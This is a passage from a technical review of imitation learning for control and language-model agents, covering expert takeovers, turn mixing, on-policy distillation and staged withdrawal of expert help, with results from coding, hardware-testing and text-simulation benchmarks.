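In HalfCheetah, a disturbance of strength 1 changes each of the six controls by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the expert tolerated large disturbances. The learner failed badly when it trained on the disturbed actions instead of the intended ones.

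Zhang and colleagues attribute DAgger's trouble on Humanoid to poor early learners. A run ends when the humanoid falls, so an early learner that keeps falling yields few labels per run. Those labels also come from states that a better learner would never reach. DAgger's guarantee applies to the best policy after enough rounds, and five rounds may be too few. DART could be suboptimal because it shaped the noise too aggressively.

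This seems to contradict Laskey and colleagues, who found that equal noise in all directions performed poorly. The strength of the noise may explain the difference. Laskey's noise had a standard deviation of 1 on every control. The strongest noise Zhang and colleagues used on Humanoid was about 0.06 per control, and they went no higher because the expert was already losing about a fifth of its steps to falls. If the two simulations used the same units, Laskey's noise was about sixteen times as strong.

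Controlling a machine that keeps twitching might bother a human expert, though not a network. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (Wang and Kantor, 2026) therefore adds the noise to the recordings afterwards, so the expert is not disturbed. As in HG-DAgger, the expert takes over when the learner is in trouble. The system then compares the policy's predicted actions along the recorded path with the expert's, and uses simulated runs to estimate how far the policy would stray. Finally, it generates nearby states, pairs them with actions that lead back to the recorded path, and trains on these as well.

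In simulations of a robot arm reaching for a lever in a cramped engine room, this method did better than the same takeovers without noise, and matched the best fixed noise level without having to try several. A planning program acted as the expert, so the tests don't show how much easier the method is for people. Unlike DART, the method still relies on takeovers, and uses noise to make each one more useful.

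### Which conditions a language-model agent meets

A language-model agent plausibly meets several of the conditions under which the error from cloning does not grow with the horizon. It chooses among discrete tokens, so it can match the expert exactly, and the exponential lower bounds for continuous actions don't apply. Ordinary training on recorded runs minimises logarithmic loss, and the model uses the same weights at every step. If the only reward is for completing the task, the total reward is also bounded, although that reward doesn't account for any damage done along the way.

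It is less certain that the learner can represent the expert. A small model may be unable to copy a larger one, and a human expert may act on knowledge that never appears in the agent's input. In the bracket test, the only language task in Foster and colleagues' experiments, the learner did worse as length increased, even though it had the same design as the expert.

The expert is also unlikely to be deterministic. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, and a programmer may fix the same bug differently on different days. The weaker guarantee then applies, so the learner may need many more recordings to get equally close to the expert. If the only reward is for completing the task, the number of recordings needed still doesn't depend on the horizon. Much of the variation may be harmless, since two differently worded commands can have the same effect. The guarantee is stronger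 when the expert's random choices have little effect on the reward.

Action chunking probably won't help agents that edit code, because it relies on errors fading while the agent acts without observing the results. A wrong edit stays in the code until someone undoes it. An agent that makes several edits before reading any results could build each one on the previous mistake.

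## Coding agents rescued partway by a stronger model

A coding agent's input includes its whole history, so the agent can drift without editing anything. If it spends ten turns on the wrong files, the code stays the same, but the input now includes ten turns of failed searching that an expert that goes straight to the right file never produces.

*Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) includes a record of one such run. The agent, a model with 32 billion parameters, had to make yamllint, a program that checks configuration files, accept a list of files to skip. On its fourth turn the agent opened config.py, the file with the bug. It then paged through this file and two others, about 50 lines at a time, rereading some pages and twice asking for lines beyond the end of a file. After 29 turns it had changed nothing, and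 a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, took over. Claude read the last two pieces of config.py, identified the cause, wrote a script that reproduced the bug and repaired the file. The project's tests then passed.

### Measuring the drift turn by turn

Lauffer and colleagues measured how far the histories of two learners, a 7B and a 32B model, move away from the expert's during a run. Both learners had already trained by behavioural cloning on Claude's runs. The measurement went as follows:

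1. Pick 10 problems at random and record 50 runs per model, with very little randomness in the models' choices.
2. Feed the history up to each turn into an embedding model, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers (here 4,096) so that similar texts get similar lists.
3. For every turn, form groups of ten histories from the same model and fit a bell-shaped distribution to each group.
4. Calculate the Fréchet distance between each learner group and each expert group, and take the average.

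If each list contained only one number, the squared Fréchet distance between two bell curves with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂ would be (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)². The distance therefore grows when the models' typical histories differ or when one model's histories vary more than the other's.

The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising more steadily. A second measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, followed a similar course. Random groups of the expert's own runs stayed close to each other throughout, so the natural spread of runs as they get longer can't explain the rise. The larger learner drifted about as much as the smaller one.

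However, Lauffer points out in *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* that an agent can drift without any outright mistake, simply by approaching the problem differently. The distance between text embeddings doesn't distinguish such an agent from one that is lost. The late turns are also harder to interpret because runs end at different times. By turn 50 only the long runs remain, and the learner's long runs may mostly be those in which it got stuck.

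### How a rescue becomes training data

Lauffer and colleagues call their remedy *on-policy expert corrections*. They produce the training data like this:

1. The learner starts on a problem and works until a randomly chosen turn between 0 and 30.
2. The expert takes over and continues to the end. It receives the learner's whole history, rewritten in the format that the expert uses for instructions and tool calls. Nobody tells it that another model wrote the earlier turns.
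3. The project's unit tests check the result. Runs that fail any test go in the bin, as do runs that the learner submitted before the expert could take over.
4. A simple filter removes repetitive runs, in which an agent takes exactly the same action three times in a row or calls a file-reading command at least 20 times in a row.
5. The learner trains on the remaining runs, but only on the expert's turns. Its own turns are *masked*, which means that they stay in the input but the learner doesn't practise reproducing them.

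If the expert only labelled the learner's turns, as in DAgger, unit tests couldn't judge the expert's actions. The expert would also have to process a separate history for each label, whereas an expert that takes over and continues the task can reuse most of its earlier computation.

But when the expert takes over and finishes the task, its own actions determine what happens next, so its later turns respond to situations the learner may never reach. Lauffer and colleagues also collected the rescues before retraining the learner. The retrained learner will make different mistakes, for which the data contains no corrections. For these reasons DAgger's guarantee doesn't apply, although collecting rescues over several rounds would bring the method closer to DAgger.

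### Results without the rescuer

The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source projects. An agent solves a problem if its changes pass the project's tests. The 32B learner had first trained on 2,000 of Claude's runs. It then received various kinds of further training and worked without help:

| Further training of the 32B learner | Problems solved |
|---|---|
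| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 rescued runs and 961 expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 rescued runs and 2,000 expert runs | 40.0% |
| The same, without the filter for repetitive runs | 36.4% |
| The same, without masking the learner's turns | 31.8% |

The learner solved 15 more problems out of 500 when trained on 1,922 runs, half of them rescued, than when trained on 3,000 expert runs, but two equally good agents could easily differ by that much. The paper's summary gives a relative improvement of 13%, which seems to refer to a comparison with 2,000 expert runs, where the learner trained on the mixture solved 23 more problems. The relative improvement over 3,000 expert runs is about 8%.

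Mixtures of rescued and expert runs worked better than either kind alone, probably because the expert rarely handles the start of a task in a rescued run, and the learner has to get that part right too.

The 7B learner had a much weaker expert, a 32B open model that had itself been trained on Claude's runs and solved 36.4% of the Verified problems when Lauffer and colleagues tested it. Rescues still raised the learner's score on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of similar problems, from 13.3% to 17%. On the Verified set it reached 20.8%, which Lauffer and colleagues report as a 14% gain over behavioural cloning. This makes it less likely that the 32B result was due to chance.

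Both learners are much weaker than current frontier agents, and all the problems came from software repair. A stronger agent may drift less, or in ways that are harder to correct. The corrector was also always a model, and a human programmer who took over after 29 turns of searching might well ignore them and start again, which would produce a different kind of training data.

The data collection also gives a rough idea of how much the learner depended on Claude before this training. On practice problems that a language model had already solved, 62.3% of runs succeeded when Claude took over partway. The 32B learner alone succeeded in 36% of its attempts at problems from the same collection. Withdrawing Claude at that stage therefore lowered the success rate by about 26 percentage points. Finding out how much of this gap the training closed would require repeating both measurements with the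 retrained learner.

Lauffer and colleagues also tested whether the timing of the takeover matters. They grouped rescued runs into three sets of 372 by the turn at which the expert took over, and added 372 expert runs to each. After training, the 32B learner solved 31.0% of the problems when the takeovers in its training set came at turns 0–6, 32.4% when they came at turns 7–15 and 32.6% when they came at turns 16–30. They conclude that later takeovers help more, but the first and last scores are only eight problems apart, and the last two differ by one. All three scores are also close to the 31.2% from before the training, so training on 744 runs made little difference whatever the timing. The groups differ in more than timing, because a late takeover can only happen on a problem that the learner hasn't already finished.

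### The learner's own turns and repetitive runs

Without masking, the 32B learner solved 41 fewer problems, too many to be due to chance, and training on the rescued runs barely improved it. Training it on runs it had completed alone made it clearly worse, even though all of those runs had passed their tests. For the 7B learner, masking made no difference to the score, and training on its own complete runs had little effect.

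An agent can pass the tests despite bad habits. If it reads the same file six times before finding the bug, the test result is the same as if it had read the file once. Training on the agent's own turns from that run then strengthens the habit along with the solution.

A small share of repetitive runs did a lot of harm. The filter removed 3.6% of the 32B learner's runs and 8.5% of the 7B learner's. When Lauffer and colleagues left these runs in, the 32B learner's score fell by 3.6 points and the 7B learner's fell from 17% to 11%, below its score before training. A run that loops contains dozens of nearly identical actions, and each counts as a training example.

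Since the learner's turns were masked, the harm must have come from the expert's turns. This is easy to believe for the 7B learner, because its expert was a small open model of the kind that often gets stuck in loops. Even Claude may continue a pattern it finds in the history. In the yamllint run, Claude's first two actions opened the next two pieces of the file, as the learner would have done.

Taken literally, the filter should have removed the yamllint run, which has well over 20 file views in a row. Yet Lauffer and colleagues say the run comes from their training data. Perhaps they filtered only the expert's turns, or took the example from the data before filtering.

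### Whether the learner gets better at recovering

A higher score could mean that the learner now recovers from its mistakes, or merely that it makes fewer. Lauffer and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort the failed runs by cause. After training on 3,000 expert runs, 17.6% of the runs ended without a submission, and half of those were stuck in a loop. With the best mixture of rescued and expert runs, 18.1% ended without a submission, and 53.7% of those were stuck in a loop. Many of the rescued runs start from a learner stuck in a loop, but including them in training didn't make loops any rarer than training on expert runs alone. The learner trained on the mixture submitted about as often as the one trained only on expert runs, and more of its submissions were right.

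*Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (Gao, Zou and Marttinen, 2026) tested recovery directly, but not on coding. Its tasks were answering questions with tools, office work, household chores in a text-based simulation and online shopping. The expert and the learner were copies of the same model, but only the expert received written advice about the task. Each training example consisted of a history and one action. Either the learner or the expert could produce the history, and either could start the action, which gave four combinations. In all four, the expert provided the target for every word of the action.

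Examples that combined the learner's history with the expert's action gave the highest success rate in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. On average, they did about two points better than examples produced entirely by the expert. Much of the difference comes from the histories. 83–85% of the learner's histories contained an uncorrected error, compared with 14–19% of the expert's, so the expert had many more mistakes to correct in the learner's histories.

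To test recovery, Gao and colleagues started the trained 14B agents from the same 100 flawed histories on each of three tasks. The agent trained on the learner's histories and the expert's actions corrected the most errors and completed the most tasks. Agents trained on the expert's histories had clearly beaten the weakest agent when they started from the beginning, but they completed about as few tasks as it did when they started from the flawed histories. An ordinary benchmark score would not have shown this weakness, because every run begins with an empty history.

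The weakest agent had trained on examples in which the learner produced both the history and the start of the action. Even an expert has trouble completing another model's half-written command. An 8B expert's action was appropriate 80% of the time when it wrote the whole action, but 56% of the time when it had to continue from the learner's reasoning and half of the learner's command. A takeover should therefore begin with a fresh action, as in Lauffer and colleagues' method. Gao and colleagues still got better results when they mixed a small share of the weaker examples with the other kinds.

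### How long the expert needs to stay

Having a strong expert model finish every run is expensive, particularly if failed runs are discarded. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, Ye, Blanchet and colleagues (2026) tried stopping the expert after a few turns and keeping every run, successful or not. Their coding test used an 8B learner, a larger model as the expert, and 70 tasks that an agent solves by typing commands into a terminal.

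The learner first trained on 1,520 expert runs. The expert then took over at a random point in 760 of the learner's own runs, for at most three turns each. The learner trained on this data solved 5.4 percentage points more tasks than the best learner trained on expert runs alone, and the expert's work cost 83% less. With only 70 tasks, the size of the gain is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 10.4 points).

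Letting the expert take three turns instead of one cost 11% more and raised the score by 7.8 points, probably because one action is often not enough to show the agent how to recover. Letting the expert continue to the end raised the score by only another 0.6 points, far less than the margin of error.

Ye and colleagues tested the success filter, which discards failed rescues, on question answering and household tasks, again with models as experts. It had no clear effect on accuracy in either. Rescuing only the runs in which the learner had failed cut the cost of the expert's work by 30% on the questions and 42% on the household tasks, with a small loss of accuracy on the questions. That loss nearly disappeared when they dropped the expert's turns after the third, although those turns made up less than 2% of the training text. They suspect that a long rescue often means the expert itself was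 struggling, which makes its last turns poor examples to copy.

These results weaken one of the main arguments for letting the expert finish, that unit tests could then separate good rescues from bad ones. They don't show that a coding learner can do without the tests, because the terminal experiment had no automatic check on its training tasks and so never compared filtered with unfiltered data. Li and colleagues found that switching between learner and expert from turn to turn beat having the expert finish by 2.5 to 2.8 points on SWE-bench Verified.

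### Similar gains in hardware testing

Before a company manufactures a chip, its engineers test the design in a simulator. They write a *testbench*, a program that feeds inputs to the simulated design, and measure its *coverage*, or how much of the design those inputs exercise. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM4Cov*, trained a 4B model to write testbenches. The agent writes a draft, reads the simulator's report and rewrites the whole file, for three rounds in all. It passes if the coverage exceeds a threshold set by a specialist. The expert was a 30B model, and training had three stages:

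| Training so far | Designs passed |
|---|---|
| None | 28.4% |
| Stage 1: the expert's drafts and the expert's repairs | 60.2% |
| Stage 2: the learner's worst drafts, repaired by the expert | 67.0% |
| Stage 3: the learner's worst drafts, repaired by the learner | 69.2% |
| *For comparison: the expert itself* | 63.9% |

The learner overtook its expert once it had trained on corrections to its own drafts. Part of the 6.8-point gain in the second stage may come from more training. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a separate comparison with equal numbers of simulator calls and training examples, and training on repairs of the learner's drafts still worked better than training on repairs of the expert's drafts. Choosing the worst drafts also led to higher scores than choosing the best, average or random ones. The test set has only 83 designs, so the 6.8-point gain amounts to five or six designs,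 but its direction agrees with the results from software repair.

In the third stage, the learner improved slightly by training on its own output, whereas the 32B coding agent got worse when it did the same. This is probably because the learner's data was selected more strictly. The simulator scores each repair, and Zhang and colleagues kept only the one that raised coverage the most. In the coding experiments, a single pass or fail result covered dozens of turns, so the data kept from a successful run could include many useless turns.

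The testbench agent also can't accumulate a misleading history, because at each round it sees only the design, the current testbench and the latest simulator report. Zhang and colleagues tested two untrained models with and without the history. The 30B model passed 63.9% of the designs without it and 59.5% with it, while the 4B model did equally well either way. Dropping the history works because the current testbench already contains whatever was useful in the earlier attempts. An agent searching an unfamiliar codebase has no such file, and would probably reread everything if it forgot what it had read.

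## Coding agents whose expert takes fewer turns as training goes on

If a stronger model takes over a run and finishes it, the learner never has to act in the situation that the takeover creates. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues let control switch many times in one run between the learner and an expert, which is again a stronger model and not a person. They apply DAgger to whole turns. A random draw before each turn decides which model acts, and the expert labels every turn.

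The learners were two Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each of the five training rounds used 512 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of real GitHub issues with tests. Li, Qiang and colleagues discarded runs that ended without a valid patch and trained the learner on the rest. Unlike in the original DAgger, they used only the newest runs in each round.

The method allows β, the expert's chance of acting at each turn, to fall to zero, but in this experiment it fell from 100% to 80% to 60% and stayed there for the last three rounds. The expert was still taking most of the turns when training ended, then took none once testing began. DAgger's guarantee doesn't apply when β is this high.

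With β at 60%, the learner rarely acts alone for long. The chance that it takes any given ten turns in a row is 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000. In a run of 40 turns, its longest stretch alone is typically three or four turns. In the test, it had to take up to 100 turns alone.

### A short mixed run

Suppose the task is to fix a calendar program that rejects 29 February. In this invented run, the draws give half the turns to each model:

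| Turn | Who acts | What happens | Action the learner trains on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | expert | searches the code for "leap" and finds two files | the same search |
| 2 | learner | opens the wrong one, holidays.py | open dates.py |
| 3 | learner | reads further down in holidays.py | open dates.py |
| 4 | expert | opens dates.py and finds the faulty rule | the same action |
| 5 | learner | rewrites the rule but leaves out a bracket | the correct edit |
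| 6 | expert | runs the tests, which crash | the same action |
| 7 | learner | adds the bracket | add the bracket |
| 8 | expert | submits the patch | the same action |

The labels at turns 3 and 7 show how to recover from the wrong file and the missing bracket, two mistakes that a recording of the expert working alone would not contain.

However, the learner spends only two turns in the wrong file, because the draw assigns turn 4 to the expert. An unaided learner might read holidays.py for twenty turns, but mixed runs with a high β contain hardly any histories like that.

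Li, Qiang and colleagues also tested a variant in which the learner acts for a random number of turns between 0 and 40, and the expert then finishes the run. Longer openings become more likely as training goes on. Lauffer and colleagues' on-policy expert corrections use the same kind of handover, but their learner trains only on the turns after it. In Li, Qiang and colleagues' variant, the expert also labels the learner's opening turns, so a learner that spent twenty turns in the wrong file would get twenty examples of how to leave it.

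### Three other ways to train the agent

Li, Qiang and colleagues compared both methods with three common alternatives:

- *Fine-tuning* here means behavioural cloning. The learner trained on 684 of the expert's runs, all of which had passed their tests.
- In *reinforcement learning*, the learner attempted each task eight times, and the tests scored the attempts. Training then made the actions in above-average attempts more likely.
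- In *on-policy distillation*, the learner completes every run alone. The expert then calculates how likely it would have been to write each token the learner wrote. Training raises the probability of tokens that the expert rates higher than the learner did, and lowers the probability of the others.

Distillation and turn mixing both use the expert's judgement of the learner's own situations, but they give the learner different information. Say the learner opens holidays.py with probability 60%, and the expert would do so with probability 5%. Distillation scores this choice ln(0.05/0.60), or about −2.5, so the learner will make it less often. But the learner isn't directed to dates.py, the correct file, until it happens to try it. Under turn mixing, the label is dates.py, so the learner gets the correct file without having to try it first.

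*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* gives a theoretical reason to prefer labels. An update based on the kind of divergence used in distillation can make a worse action more likely, even if the expert earns more reward than the learner. Training on the expert's own choices guarantees improvement under the paper's assumptions.

### Scores without the expert

The finished agents worked alone on 466 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems (the other 34 would not build) and on 100 SWE-Gym tasks kept out of training.

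| Training | 4B: Verified | 8B: Verified | 4B: SWE-Gym | 8B: SWE-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% | 5% | 2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% | 8% | 4% |
| Fine-tuning | 22.9% | 23.4% | 15% | 12% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% | 16% | 16% |
| Learner starts, expert finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% | 16% | 17% |
| Turn mixing | 27.3% | 29.8% | 17% | 19% |

The 4B learner solved 18 more Verified problems with turn mixing than with distillation, and 13 more than with expert completion. Chance alone could produce gaps that large between two equally good agents, but the five methods rank in the same order for the 8B learner, which makes that explanation less likely.

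The reinforcement learning result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general. That learner trained on 293 tasks, compared with 2,338 for the other methods. It also started from a low level of performance, and the method learns nothing from a task if all eight attempts fail. If a learner succeeds in 5% of its attempts on average, it will fail all eight on about two-thirds of tasks or more.

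Fine-tuning also used fewer runs than the online methods, which collected up to 2,560. Li, Qiang and colleagues therefore compared the 4B learners again on 100 of the Verified problems, this time with equal numbers of training samples. After 3,000 samples, turn mixing and expert completion both reached 20%, and distillation reached 13%. With more samples, turn mixing rose to 26%, while fine-tuning peaked at 20% and ended at 19%. The expert's turns seem to help most at the beginning, when a learner working alone produces many unproductive runs.

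### Divergence from the expert

To see whether the 4B learner drifted without help, Li, Qiang and colleagues had it attempt 100 SWE-Gym tasks alone. For every token it wrote, they divided the probability the learner gave the token by the probability the expert would have given it. The average logarithm of this ratio estimates the *reverse KL divergence*, which is zero if the two models always agree. A value of 0.10 means a token was typically about 11% more likely under the learner than under the expert.

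During fine-tuning, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126. With either turn mixing or expert completion, it dropped to about 0.10 and stayed there. With distillation, it fell more slowly and was still near 0.126 after 3,000 samples.

Covariate shift would produce this kind of rebound. Turn mixing avoided it even though its training runs contained few long unaided stretches. But the figures are averages over whole runs, so they don't show whether the divergence still grew from turn to turn.

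### What kinds of failure remained

Claude Opus 4.7 sorted the 4B learner's failed runs by their main cause. Converted from percentages to approximate numbers of runs, the results were:

| Outcome of 466 runs | Fine-tuning | Distillation | Expert finishes | Turn mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 107 | 109 | 114 | 127 |
| Submitted a patch that didn't solve the problem | 194 | 221 | 225 | 212 |
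| Changed the wrong file | 83 | 67 | 53 | 65 |
| Submitted code that crashed | 71 | 62 | 61 | 52 |
| Submitted nothing | 11 | 7 | 13 | 10 |

Compared with fine-tuning, turn mixing produced 18 fewer patches to the wrong file and 19 fewer that crashed. About half of that improvement came as solved problems and half as patches that ran but didn't solve the problem. Expert completion produced the fewest patches to the wrong file. Li, Qiang and colleagues suggest that a long stretch of expert work teaches the learner to navigate a codebase.

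They also point out that, among runs without a submission, repetitive loops made up 44% after distillation and 23% after turn mixing. These are about three runs out of seven and two out of ten, so they aren't evidence that turn mixing prevents loops. The untrained model submitted nothing in almost half its runs, and all four methods in the table largely eliminated that failure.

These experiments don't show whether reducing the expert's share in stages helped. Li, Qiang and colleagues report results for only one schedule of β and don't compare gradual with abrupt withdrawal. A constant β of 60% might have worked just as well. The evidence on schedules comes from simpler tasks.

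### Lengthening the learner's runs

In on-policy distillation the expert never acts, so errors can build up from the first turn. In *TCOD*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects training in three text-based simulations: household chores (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and school science experiments (ScienceWorld). The experts were again models.

As the smallest learners trained on the household tasks, their divergence from the expert rose and their success rate fell to almost zero. Larger learners improved, but their total divergence over a whole run started at around 1,000 and fell only to about 60. Within a run, divergence increased from turn to turn.

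The increase may occur because the learner is choosing worse actions in unfamiliar situations, and the expert correctly gives them a low probability. Or the expert may itself be unreliable in situations it would never get into, which would make its ratings a poor guide. Wang, Zhang and colleagues leave the question open, since errors accumulate either way, but the answer affects the choice of remedy. If the expert can still choose good actions in these situations, its labels can teach the learner to recover. Otherwise, the learner has to stay close to familiar situations until it has improved.

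TCOD takes the cautious approach and makes the learner's part of a run longer as training progresses. At training step n, the learner takes at most

k = 1 + ⌊n/2⌋ turns,

where the brackets mean rounding down. It takes one turn at the first step, 11 at step 20, and the full 30 from step 58 of 250. There are two versions:

- In the *forward* version, the learner starts the task and the run simply stops after k turns. The expert never acts.
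- In the *backward* version, the expert's part comes from a recording of a successful run. For a 12-turn recording, the expert's first 11 turns are replayed and the learner makes the last move. One turn at a time, the learner then takes over more of the task, and from step 22 it does everything.

The backward version withdraws help in stages all the way to zero. In the household tasks, where the expert was a 7B model that had already trained on them by reinforcement learning, the finished learners had these success rates without help:

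| Training | 3B: familiar rooms | 3B: new rooms | 7B: familiar rooms | 7B: new rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 32.1% | 25.4% | 54.3% | 48.7% |
| On-policy distillation | 65.7% | 60.5% | 75.4% | 72.1% |
| TCOD, backward | 77.9% | 70.9% | 86.4% | 77.6% |
| TCOD, forward | 81.4% | 79.2% | 82.1% | 76.1% |
| *For comparison: the expert* | 85.7% | 76.9% | 85.7% | 76.9% |

Both versions clearly beat ordinary distillation in the familiar rooms. The forward version never let the expert act, yet it did better than the other for the 3B learner and slightly worse for the 7B learner. So much of the benefit seems to come from starting with short runs rather than from the expert's help.

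The 7B learner also succeeded at some household tasks that its expert had failed ten times in a row. On 121 tasks chosen for that reason, its success rate was 20.7% after backward training and 13.2% after ordinary distillation, compared with 6.6% for the expert when it tried again.

Staged withdrawal temporarily lowered performance. In the backward version, the success rate in training runs was high at first, since the learner had little left to do, and then dropped as its share grew. Performance on the test tasks in familiar rooms also dipped midway through training before recovering, while results in new rooms stayed fairly stable. An evaluation at that stage might have wrongly suggested that the learner couldn't cope without the expert. The paper's main text describes the rise as steady, but the curves in its appendix show the dip.

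Adding turns more slowly gave no clear advantage. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tried adding a turn every four or six steps, which delayed full-length runs until steps 116 and 174 respectively. For a 1.7B learner, average success on the three simulations stayed between 18.2% and 18.8% at every pace. For a 4B learner, the fastest pace gave the highest average in both versions, by about one percentage point.

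The collapse of ordinary distillation may also be less general than it appears. In that comparison, Wang, Zhang and colleagues report that a 1.7B learner trained by ordinary distillation from a 30B expert had a 0.3% success rate on household tasks. A later experiment with the same model sizes, software, learning rate, batch size and number of steps reached 23.6%. Nothing in the two descriptions obviously explains the gap. The gap suggests that small differences in implementation can determine whether training fails, and that TCOD's very large gains for this learner depend on an unusually bad baseline.

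### Schedules that end at zero

*On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that later experiment. Its method, Guided-OPD, is the closest match to the question of how to withdraw an expert. As in turn mixing, a random draw before each turn decides whether the learner or the expert acts. The learner gets the expert's ratings on its own turns, as in distillation, and learns to imitate the expert's actions on the expert's turns. The expert's share of turns starts at 100%, falls to zero over the first 200 training steps and stays at zero for the last 50.

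Li, Zheng and colleagues used the 1.7B learner to compare three curves for reducing the expert's share of turns with three fixed shares. A fixed share is a form of abrupt withdrawal, because the expert keeps acting until training ends and then stops. All the success rates below are for the learner alone, averaged over the same three simulations. The partial-credit score, out of 100, covers only shopping and science.

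| Expert's share of turns during training | Success without help | Partial-credit score |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary distillation) | 16.1% | 32.3 |
| Fixed at 25% | 16.1% | 34.4 |
| Fixed at 50% | 15.6% | 35.2 |
| Fixed at 75% | 14.8% | 35.9 |
| Falls to zero, fastest at the start (exponential) | 15.8% | 34.4 |
| Falls to zero at a constant rate (linear) | 17.0% | 36.1 |
| Falls to zero, slowly at both ends (cosine) | 19.9% | 37.9 |

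The learners that had expert help until the end of training completed no more tasks than the one that never had any. When the expert took a larger fixed share of the turns, the learners completed fewer tasks but earned more partial credit. Li, Zheng and colleagues conclude that constant help turns the learner into an imitator that gets through many intermediate steps but hasn't learnt to recover without hints.

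The total amount of help can't explain why the cosine schedule did best. Under that schedule, the expert takes about 40% of the turns over the whole of training, which is between two of the fixed shares that did worse. The linear schedule has the same overall share but spreads the turns differently. After 50 steps, the expert still takes 85% of the turns under the cosine schedule and 75% under the linear one. After 150 steps, it takes 15% under the cosine schedule and 25% under the linear one.

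The exponential schedule is harder to interpret because it both cuts the expert's share early and gives less help in total. If the share ended at 1%, for instance, it would already have fallen to 32% after 50 steps.

It is unclear whether the expert's share of turns has to decline gradually. Learners on a declining schedule end training acting almost or entirely alone, while those with a fixed share never do. The cosine learner may have done well because of those last 50 steps rather than because the expert left slowly. One could test this by letting the expert take every turn for 100 steps, then training the learner alone for the remaining 150. This would give the same amount of help as the cosine schedule, but Li, Zheng and colleagues did not try it, and neither did the other experiments covered here.

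The schedules also differ by only a few points, and Li, Zheng and colleagues give no margins of error. Their main comparison is somewhat stronger, because the cosine schedule beat ordinary distillation on average success for all three sizes of learner, by 3.7 to 4.2 points.

The result for fixed shares seems to conflict with the coding experiment, where the expert kept 60% of the turns to the end and the learner still did best. One difference is that on the learner's own turns, the coding experiment gives it the expert's action, which can show it how to recover, while Guided-OPD only rates what it did. Seeing the expert's actions may make up for some of the missing practice, but the tasks and models also differ too much to be sure.

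More expert help isn't always better, even in tasks with no environment to interact with. In *From Dissonance to Orchestration*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) let an expert write part of a learner's solutions to maths problems. Peak accuracy was 67.0% with no intervention, 68.5% with 15.6% intervention and 64.5% with 31.5%. However, the learner with the most help kept more of its peak accuracy as training continued.

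### Letting disagreement set the expert's share

*Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the expert is more likely to replace a turn the more it disagrees with the learner, whereas a schedule ignores how a particular run is going. The learner proposes a whole turn, and the expert calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. If r is the expert's probability for a token divided by the learner's, the token's disagreement score is r − 1 − ln r. The score is zero when the two agree and 1.4 when the expert considers the token a tenth as likely as the learner does. If the turn's average score is s, the probability that the expert replaces the turn is s/(1 + s).

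One household task was to cool an apple and put it in a microwave. At the start of training, the learner tried five times in a row to use the microwave without walking over to it. The expert then walked there and opened it. When the same task came up 111 batches later, the learner walked to the microwave and opened it without help. The disagreement score for opening the microwave had fallen from 0.85 to 0.29, and the probability of an intervention had fallen with it, from 46% to 22%.

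In another task, finding two pens, the number of interventions fell from nine to zero. Liu, Luo and colleagues present this as the learner gaining full control. The learner did complete the later run alone, but the reported scores suggest that the expert would usually still have stepped in at that stage. The scores in that run lie between 0.16 and 0.52, which means the expert had a 14–34% chance of stepping in at each turn. The chance of getting through all 21 turns without an intervention was therefore at most about 4%.

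The final tests, in which the learner had no help, are better evidence. On the science tasks, a 1.7B learner with a 4B expert scored 27.5% with Liu, Luo and colleagues' method, compared with 17.1% for ordinary distillation, 18.7% for TCOD and 16.2% for Guided-OPD. When their method and Guided-OPD were given the same number of interventions, theirs scored 24.2% and Guided-OPD 13.1%, so extra help doesn't explain the difference. Drawing interventions at random also worked better than having the expert step in whenever the score passed a fixed threshold, which led to 23.2% with the best of three thresholds.

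The ranking of the older methods is less certain. Liu, Luo and colleagues found TCOD better than Guided-OPD on the science tasks and all six types of household task. Li, Zheng and colleagues had found Guided-OPD better on average for every size of learner, but they used a 30B expert instead of a 4B one. Each group also ran its own version of its competitors' methods, so it is not clear which schedule is best.

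The disagreement rule also needs the expert's probability for every token the learner writes. The providers of many of the strongest commercial models don't release these probabilities, and a human overseer couldn't supply them.

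## Language-model agents left to run without help

Lauffer and colleagues found that a coding agent's history drifts away from an expert's when nobody corrects the agent, but some of that drift may only reflect a different way of working. Testing whether mistakes cause further mistakes requires a task with exactly one right answer at every step.

### Planted errors in a running sum

Sinha, Arun and colleagues built such a task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). The model first receives a list of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn it gets one of the words, looks up the number and reports the new running total. The task requires no planning and no knowledge beyond the list. All but the two smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested got the first turn right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns, even the best of them, with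 32 billion parameters, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

The models stayed almost perfect over long runs when they had to do only one part of the task, either looking up numbers or adding two numbers. Most of the difficulty came from doing both while keeping track of the total.

Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model changed its previous total by the right amount, even if that total was already wrong, so a single error counted only once. Accuracy per turn still fell as the runs went on.

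A model's accuracy could fall over many turns because the history gets longer or because it contains more errors. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues wrote the model's earlier answers themselves, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an entirely correct history, the smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, while models with over 200 billion parameters remained nearly perfect. But the models, including the largest ones, did worse as the share of errors in the history increased.

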